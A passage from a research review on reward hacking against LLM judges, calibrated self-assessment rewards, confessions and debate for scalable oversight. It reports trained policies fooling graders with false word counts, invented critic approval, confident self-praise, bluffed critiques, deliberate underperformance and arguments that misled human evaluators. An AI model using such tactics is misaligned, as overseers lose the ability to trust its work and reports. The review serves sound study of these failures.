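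The remedy also depends on the judge being able to solve the task. On the programming problems, committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Lin and colleagues found a similar threshold on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. There, using their own answers as references helped only judges that could answer more than about half of the questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o's agreement with financial experts fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer, when it used its own responses as references. (Agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.)

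Gozel (2026), *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, shows how such a failure develops with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in rounds of eight, and a search kept the two best from each round as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests measured true correctness. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

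| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the line responsible, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. Having the judge write its own solution before grading removed the problem because that solution was correct. In the second task, the judge's solution accepted badly formed durations, and programs with the same fault matched it. In one run, the final programs got exactly the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's flawed solution.

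Even the success on intervals may have been partly luck. When Gozel asked Opus 4.8 to solve that task three times, it succeeded once. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. A few trial solutions identified the right judge here when a general ranking of models would not have. The experiment covers only four small tasks, two of which were too easy to produce any faulty programs.

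Having the judge answer before it grades is harder to apply to tasks with many acceptable answers, such as essays or product designs, because good work need not match the judge's own. Even in physics, a reference solution can make a grader too rigid. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that supplying the solution resolved 85% of the cases where judges had been too generous, but raised the number of cases where they rejected valid work from 9 to 12.

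The remedy is also rare in practice. Gozel examined the default prompts and examples in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 where the remedy could apply. None had the judge commit to its own answer first. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the policy's answer already in view, the approach that left the false-positive rate in Zhou's study at 0.719. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated graders and so has an interest in such findings, but has published the evidence for each classification.

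### What sets the pace of exploitation

Haosen Wang studied how quickly and how far training exploits different judges. Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems, which they answered with written reasoning. The judges were separate models that stayed fixed during training and saw no reference answer. Each policy's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

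Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers went from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training on true correctness instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points but produced no clear gain for the smaller one, so the judge alone doesn't explain the smaller policy's lack of improvement.

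Wang's results extend Zhou's to policies that show their reasoning. The errors the judges accepted were again ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that an automatic check had marked wrong, 127 used a wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem. Nearly all of the other 11 were actually correct or open to dispute.

Wang tested whether exploitation depends on the capability gap, meaning how far the judge is ahead of the policy, or on the judge's own quality. The test tracked how far each judge's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from its starting value. The 3-billion-parameter judge's rate had fallen by 30% after about 17 training steps, compared with 45 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. Late in training, the falls were 82% for the smaller judge and 41% for the larger. These results count against the capability-gap theory, because the smaller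 judge was further ahead of the smaller policy than the larger judge was of the larger one, and so should have resisted exploitation at least as long.

Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were exploited less by the end. Their initial AUROC correlated at −0.69 with the final fall in the rejection rate. The capability gap correlated with that fall at only −0.30, which could easily be chance. But the two measures overlap, and 12 combinations are too few to show that one predicts better than the other.

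Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of how much its rejection rate fell. With the smaller policy, the rate fell by 37% for a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, 67% for a Llama judge with 8 billion and 85% for an OLMo judge with 7 billion. Errors also carried over between judges less than Zhou's account of a shared weakness might suggest. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges only partly fooled it. Llama was also the judge least affected by the policy's training in Zhou's experiment, so the benefit of using a different judge may depend on which one a developer picks.

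None of Wang's judges could reason before giving a verdict, and none committed to its own answer first. Only one was smaller than the policy it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment barely tests judges that are weaker than the models they grade.

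## Rewarding the self-assessment separately from the work

The remedies so far, from hiding a self-assessment to having the judge answer first, are meant to keep the self-assessment from affecting the grade. None of them rewards the policy for reporting honestly, and its users may need its reports. The alternative is to grade the self-assessment for accuracy, so that an honest report earns a reward even when the work has failed.

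When training doesn't reward honest reports, how often a model makes them depends largely on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles with answers that a program can check. The model had already learned to admit failed attempts, and reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, the final model solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of its failures. In another test, the researchers restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, and the final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

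### Scoring a stated confidence

Suppose a policy's answer has a chance p of being right, and the policy states a confidence of q. Let a be 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong, and let the penalty be the squared error (q − a)². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Changing q doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only when q = p, so the policy does best by stating its true chance of being right. With p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1. If the reward instead rises with q, as it does with a reward model biased toward high confidence scores, the policy does best by stating 1 whatever p is.

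A scoring rule is *proper* if no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Some natural-looking rules are not proper, such as penalizing the absolute rather than squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a. If a is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the average penalty is 0.48 for stating 0.6 but 0.40 for stating 1, so the policy gets a better expected score by claiming certainty.

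A proper penalty has its own loophole when the policy also chooses the answer. The policy can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and pay no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a reward for being right:

reward = a − (q − a)²

An honest policy's expected reward is now p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the policy does better by giving its best answer as well as by reporting its confidence honestly. With p = 0.6, honesty earns 0.36 on average, claiming certainty earns 0.20, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

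### Training with a calibration term

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. A program checked only whether each answer exactly matched a reference answer, so the stated confidence could not affect whether the answer counted as right.

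The table compares the result with ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

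The policy became much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Its AUROC on HotpotQA also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so it didn't just lower its confidence on every answer. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The reward may reduce accuracy more in other settings. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B. The model scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, compared with 40.0% for an ordinarily trained model that also stated its confidence. Across five maths benchmarks, the gap between the two models was under one percentage point.

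Ma and colleagues' own method rewards the two parts of an output separately. It reinforces the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence only for calibration. This also removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers, because the answer gets no credit for a confidence that matches it. The method reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.13. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the error doubled to 0.26.

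### When a wrong answer pays

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards leave the loophole open. They describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence c: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. The reward is *non-hackable* if it meets three conditions:

- Higher confidence raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones.
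- The policy does best by stating its true chance of being right.
- An honest policy earns more when its chance of being right is higher.

The third condition is that a policy must not gain by failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues' reward meets this condition, but it would not if the squared-error penalty were doubled. An honest policy with probability p of being correct would then have an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, the average reward for an honest attempt is −0.12, so the policy does better by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the original squared one, giving up is better whenever p is below about 0.65.

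Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random. The table shows the model's accuracy by question difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
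| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Consistent with the theory, the hackable rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, where giving up most often earns the higher reward. On a set of difficult maths problems, both reduced accuracy to almost zero. On an easier set, however, the doubled penalty did no harm, even on questions that the policy got right only a third of the time. The theory identifies which behaviour earns the most reward, but not whether training will produce it.

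A non-hackable reward can still be *biased*. Tan and colleagues say that it has an overconfidence bias if overstating the true chance lowers the expected reward less than understating it by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if overstating lowers it more. Squared error has neither bias. If the true chance is 0.6, stating either 0.8 or 0.4 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. One of their alternatives gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. With the same true chance, stating 0.8 then lowers the expected reward by 0.077 and stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038, so a policy that is unsure of its own chances should err on the low side.

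In the experiments, policies mostly erred in the direction of the reward's bias, and they were most overconfident after training on correctness alone. Developers therefore have some control over whether a model ends up overconfident or underconfident. But the reward biased towards underconfidence also cut accuracy on the easiest of the difficult maths problems from 53% to 33%, even though it is non-hackable. Meeting the three conditions therefore doesn't guarantee that training goes well.

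### A proof and its review

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to write a full review of its own mathematical proofs, which is more informative than a single number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that before this training, when a model wrote a proof and judged it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier easily found flaws.

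The researchers first trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's faults and scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Math experts supplied the scores for the initial training data. Because a verifier could match these scores while inventing faults, the researchers also trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real. After they added this check to the verifier's training, the average quality of its analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

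The policy then learned to write a proof followed by a review that ends in a self-score. Its reward for a correctly formatted response is

0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − verifier's score|) × (quality of the review)

The table gives the reward when the review gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score | Self-score 1 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
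| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the policy earns the most by giving itself the same score as the verifier. It has no incentive to write a bad proof and admit it, because that earns 0.24, while a good proof earns at least 0.76. But the formula uses the absolute difference between the two scores, so it doesn't reward honest uncertainty. If a policy estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, it maximizes its expected reward by claiming a 1.

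The verifier's prompt contains the problem and the proof but not the review, so the self-score can't influence the grade for the work. The meta-verifier reads the review, and its instructions are to accept a review that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. A false claim of perfection can therefore get full marks from the meta-verifier, and only the comparison with the verifier's score penalizes it.

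Shao and colleagues tested the self-scores on problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The policy wrote 32 proofs of each problem, and those it rated highest were much better than average, but the verifier also marked the proofs in this test. The best independent evidence comes from experts who marked the system's final proofs for recent competitions. Using a large search in which the same model wrote and checked proofs, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified real faults in its reviews.

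### A confession with its own reward

OpenAI introduced a more complete separation in December 2025. After answering, the policy receives another prompt to write a *confession*, which lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any doubts or conflicts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the answer's reward, so a policy that cheated on the task loses no reward by admitting it.

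*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a deliberately weak judge graded both the work and the self-assessment. The policy had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The policy learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. One letter opens "Dear beloved patrons, colleagues, and fellow lovers of food and folly. (12)", which has 11 words in the published translation. These labels are self-assessments inside the work. They fooled the judge, which became worse at detecting violations as training went on.

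The confessions became more accurate over the same period and ended close to 100%, even though the same judge graded them. In the confession for the letter, the policy admitted that it had tried to alternate the sentence lengths and failed. Barak and colleagues' explanation is that an honest confession is the easiest way to satisfy the judge. Checking one fault that the policy has pointed out is much easier than finding every fault in an answer.

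This argument holds even if the judge is unreliable. Honesty earns more reward whenever the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. For example, if the judge accepts half of all false denials, honesty still earns more as long as the judge accepts more than half of the true admissions.

A judge that accepted every admission would also train the policy to confess to faults that weren't there. The published results show little sign of this. On tests where the policy had behaved well, it mostly didn't mention bad behaviour or correctly denied it, both before and after confession training. Where it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to link the bad behaviour to a failed objective. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where the policy often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

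Confessions were less reliable when the policy had broken a rule out of confusion than when it had done so on purpose. A policy can't report an error it hasn't detected, which limits every method in this section.

### Is the method circular?

All of these rewards depend on whether the self-assessment is true. Damani and colleagues had reference answers to check against, but most work that developers give to an LLM judge has none. If the judge's verdict is treated as the truth and the claim can sway the judge, a policy can get a false claim counted as accurate by swaying the verdict to match it.

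Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses the same problem for forecasts that influence the events they predict, such as a forecast of inflation that leads people to buy early. In one of Chan's models, a stated probability q moves the true probability from p to αq + (1 − α)p, where α measures the forecast's influence. For grading, p is the chance that the judge would accept the answer if the stated confidence had no influence. An α of 0.2 means that raising the stated confidence from 0 to 100% makes acceptance 20 percentage points more likely. For comparison, the comment "correct code" raised acceptance of wrong programs by 8 to 25 points.

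Putting this into Damani and colleagues' reward gives an expected value of

2(1 − α)pq − (1 − 2α)q²

For α below 0.5, this is highest at q = (1 − α)p / (1 − 2α), or at 1 if that exceeds 1. With p = 0.6, the policy should state 0.8 instead of 0.6 when α = 0.2, and claim certainty once α reaches about 0.29. The inflation is greater than under the penalty alone, where the best report for α = 0.2 is 0.63, because a swayed judge also sets the policy's reward for being right.

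A different scoring formula can reduce the problem but not remove it in general. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the best report is not honest. For yes-or-no outcomes, if the report has limited influence on the outcome, they can design rules that bring the best report as close as desired to the outcome's probability once the report has been made. When the report sways a judge, though, that outcome is the judge accepting the answer, and its probability may still be far from the probability that the answer is right.

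### Separate channels

The simplest solution is to hide an output's claims about itself from the grader. DeepSeek's verifier isn't given the self-review, so α is zero and the policy can't raise its score by sounding confident.

This removes the influence of the claim but leaves the judge's own errors. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge accepted about 72% of the answers before training, although only 21% were right. If such a judge's verdicts were treated as the truth, a policy that couldn't tell which of its answers were right would do best by stating 72% confidence in each one, which would be perfectly calibrated to the judge but far above the policy's actual accuracy.

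DeepSeek's reward has the same weakness. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, a policy that correctly gives itself a 0 earns 0.76, while a self-score of 1 would earn 1.00. The policy and the verifier may also miss the same flaws, because each round of training started the policy from a copy of the verifier. Shao and colleagues try to keep the verifier ahead of the policy by using more computation to label its training data. They run many independent analyses of each new proof, check the faults these report, and label the proof correct only if no fault is confirmed. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

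A policy that can't influence the verifier through its review could still write in the proof itself that every step is rigorous, just as OpenAI's policy put false word counts in its letter. Graders therefore still need protection against self-praise in the work, even when there is a separate channel for honest reports.

Separating the rewards within one output is another option, but its effect on admissions of failure is uncertain. When GRPO makes a failed attempt less probable, it also makes any admission of failure in that attempt less probable. When Feng and colleagues shielded the admission from this penalty in three pairs of runs, the share of failures that the policy admitted was 19 percentage points higher on average. Larger follow-ups, with up to 20 pairs, did not show that shielding reliably made this share more consistent between runs.

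### Ground truth on part of the data

A developer who can check some of the work independently can limit the circularity. Suppose a random half of the tasks get a true check and the judge decides the rest, and the policy can't tell which are which. The claim's average influence then halves. In the example with p = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the best report falls from 0.8 to 0.675, which is still inflated.

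It would be better not to score the claim when no true check is available. The policy then receives a proper score on the checked tasks and a fixed amount on the others, so it has no reason to exaggerate. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this scheme for human evaluators, such as students who grade each other's assignments while teaching assistants check a few. The scheme gave stronger guarantees of honesty, with fewer checks, than a large class of *peer-prediction* mechanisms, which reward people according to how their reports relate to other people's.

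Peer prediction is attractive because it needs no ground truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models and proves that, at the training equilibrium, every model does best by answering honestly and informatively. It also reports that the method resists deception better as the capability gap between a strong model and its weaker peers grows. But the tests of judging panels showed that models often make the same mistakes, and agreement on a shared mistake can look like confirmation.

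A developer can sometimes plant errors in a model's answers, so that the correct self-assessment is known in advance. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a training set of 385 factual questions, each used once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The next message asks the model whether its answer was true, and no grader has to decide which reply is honest.

These schemes work only if honesty on checkable tasks carries over to the rest. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that it partly does. Calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question used in training. On other datasets it was 0.21, about half the starting model's error. The questions in those datasets also had definite answers, so honesty could carry over less well to essays or research reports. A policy might also learn to recognize which tasks have a true check and be honest only on those.

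### The price of an admission

When the truth can be only partly checked, the developer has to decide how much to reward an admission. Tests, for example, can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards for this situation. Their models judged whether a given program was correct, not whether their own work was, but the incentives are the same. A model always earned b for the verdict "correct", since that verdict was not checked, and earned r for the verdict "buggy" only if it gave an input on which the program failed.

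If a model finds such an input with probability p, then on a buggy program honesty earns pr on average and bluffing earns b. Honesty should therefore survive training when pr is greater than b. For a model that finds a valid input 73.5% of the time, the reward for the honest verdict must be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. In tests on code, logic problems and school maths, no run that started with pr above b ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs that started with pr slightly below b also avoided this, because training raised p before bluffing took over.

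Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily causes the opposite error. When pr was twice b, two code models recognized correct programs about as often as before training. When pr was three times b, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. A policy rewarded too heavily for admitting faults in its own work could make the same error.

The timing of the reward also matters. Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could restore admissions of failure while the policy still made them occasionally, but not once it had stopped making them. A model may still have the knowledge needed for an honest report after it stops giving one. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a simple classifier could still recover the correct verdict from the model's internal state after the model had stopped stating it.

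## Debate and the grading of stronger models by weaker ones

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that the supervisor could not have done and can only partly check. A company faces this problem when it uses an older model to judge a newer one in training, and a manager faces it when an AI system provides an analysis of a subject the manager doesn't know well. In both cases, much of what the grader learns about the work comes from the graded model's own description of it.

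Anchoring should do the most damage when a weaker model grades a stronger one, because the grader can catch fewer errors itself. Suppose a grader's checks catch a fraction c of a policy's wrong outputs. For the rest, it relies on what the output says about itself and accepts a share t of them, so its false-positive rate is (1 − c)t. If a confident account raises t from 0.5 to 0.8, a grader with c = 0.9 accepts an extra 3% of the wrong outputs, and one with c = 0.3 accepts an extra 21%. These estimates may be too low, since judges sometimes defer to a claim even after their own checks have contradicted it.

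### When checking is easier than producing

The usual reply is that a grader doesn't have to be as capable as the policy, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, following a marked route through a maze is easier than finding one. Developers can also automate many checks. A program that counts the rows in a database gets the same result regardless of the number stated in the policy's output.

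Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared how well models solve tasks with how well they check answers, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and were right 76% to 91% of the time as checkers. A checker that accepted every answer from such a model would already be right 60% to 74% of the time, so the advantage of checking over solving is smaller than it looks.

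These figures also describe models checking answers from a model of the same strength, whereas the judge in scalable oversight is weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. If that judge checked answers by solving the puzzles independently, Zhou's bound would still allow a false-positive rate of almost 90%.

The reply holds when the output contains something that settles the question, such as a completed puzzle, a formal proof or a program with thorough tests. It is much weaker for claims that nothing is missing. For example, to confirm that a security review found every flaw, a checker must repeat most of the review. The reply is also weak when quality is a matter of judgment, or when only later events can show whether the work was right.

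### One advocate or two

Researchers study the harder cases with two kinds of experiment. In the first, *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. The judge can ask questions, but nobody argues the other side, so the judge is like a grader reading an unchallenged self-assessment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position.

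In *debate*, a second model argues against the first in front of the same judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the hope that competition will give the models an incentive to find and explain subtle flaws that a weaker judge would miss.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using 128 two-choice questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The consultant had to argue once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

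That is an easy comparison to win, since a judge who always trusts such a consultant is right only half the time. Debate clearly beat the harder baseline, a judge answering alone, when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. On questions without hidden information, such as maths and logic, it helped little or not at all.

When the consultant argued for its own preferred answer, which is closer to what a real policy does, the judges were equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. On the text questions without an article, the consultant was right 84% of the time, so a judge that always agreed would have scored 84% without catching any errors. When a second model argued the other side, the judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

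Elasky and colleagues had one model propose an answer and argue for it, and let a second model, the critic, agree or disagree. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. When only the proposer argued, the judges accepted more of its answers, right or wrong, much as the comment "correct code" raised acceptance of both right and wrong programs. In three of the five pairs, adding a critic lowered the false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed how often judges rejected right answers.

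The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges did less checking of their own. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. These judges treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. A critic can therefore become one more authority that judges defer to, although five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's lack of advantage or the judges' reduced checking mattered more.

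Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar technologies such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the group that had a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to chance.

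When the AI judges' instructions included no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the judge's verdicts, which none of the experiments above did. They trained it with and without a critic. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI model supplies the reward. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge solved 67% of the test problems when it tried them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

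The problems resembled those of the AIME maths competition. In the runs without a critic, the judge received the problem and the policy's written solution, but not the policy's private reasoning, and assessed eight times whether the final answer was right. The share of favourable verdicts, r, was the policy's reward. A program compared the answers with the known ones, but only to measure accuracy.

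In the debate runs, the judge also received a critique, limited to 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. The same policy learned to write both solutions and critiques, with a reward of r for a solution and 1 − r for a critique of it. If six of the eight verdicts favoured a solution, the reward was 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. A final comparison run rewarded the policy for matching the known answers.

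| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on known answers, a modest gain of two points. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more, because a developer without known answers can't see when the peak occurs and so can't stop training there. Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as reliable as before.

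Without a critic, the policy developed an extreme form of self-assessment, writing comments into its solutions as if they came from the judge or an opponent. The rate of this behaviour was about 90% when training was 30% complete, and almost 100% by the time it was 60% complete.

One published example is a counting problem. A boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so that only the set of letters remaining from the first seven could vary, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over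 all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704.

The solution then included an imaginary review by Bob, the critic named in the policy's prompt: "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Near the end were the words "Confident. I'm right." The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but it repeated the faulty argument and accepted 128.

It isn't clear how much of the reward came from such comments, because the solution also contained a plausible shortcut. Measuring the comments' effect would require grading the same solution without them. The comments' wording may partly reflect the prompt, which mentioned Bob, a judge and a reward even when training involved no critic.

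In the debate runs, late solutions no longer showed this behaviour, though they still used shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The behaviour probably disappeared because invented approval from Bob does little to persuade a judge who then reads Bob's actual objection.

To keep training stable, the researchers used a learning rate a quarter as large in the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This weakens the comparison, because smaller updates slow exploitation as well as learning and could account for part of the stability. A run without a critic at the lower rate would show how large that part is.

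### When the critic stops helping

The benefit depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also cite another team's training experiment in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. A word limit has a drawback, though, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

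In most of the debate runs, the critic's prompt told it to be honest and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it got more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Late in training, it pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of the problem.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker version of the judge, which could not reason privately and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver answer the critique made the policy nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. The extra turn did not help the normal judge.

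Other changes removed the benefit or failed to replace it:

- Critics that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic, and neither did a version of the game that allowed draws.
- When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy exploited it faster.
- When the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps, it reached a lower peak and its accuracy then fell more quickly.

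A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may still struggle to lead a judge to the right verdict. The researchers trained some critics on known answers, and those critics learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. Critics rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

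Maths also suits a critic, because the critic can point to a definite error. The judge's task was still harder than finding an error, because a flawed argument can end in the right number, so a judge that notices a mistake may still have to work out the answer. Value judgments and other open-ended questions have no agreed answer for the critic to appeal to, and Kenton and colleagues regard whether debate helps with them as the most critical open question.

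Results from the same study may explain why policies learn to exploit judges so readily. Rewards based on known answers were much higher on training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when the judge gave the reward, which means that whatever earned a high reward on one problem tended to earn it on others too. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to individual questions.

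### Human evaluators

People can also be the weaker grader. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose one of two answers and argued for it, so its human evaluators had the role of a judge in consultancy.

The training rewards came from reward models and tests, not from the evaluators. For the questions, one of two reward models scored the answers, one trained on people's judgments of arguments and the other on their general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

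Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to assess each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how training changed the share of all outputs both groups approved and the share of wrong outputs they approved. The second measure uses only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

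| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% / 47.9% |

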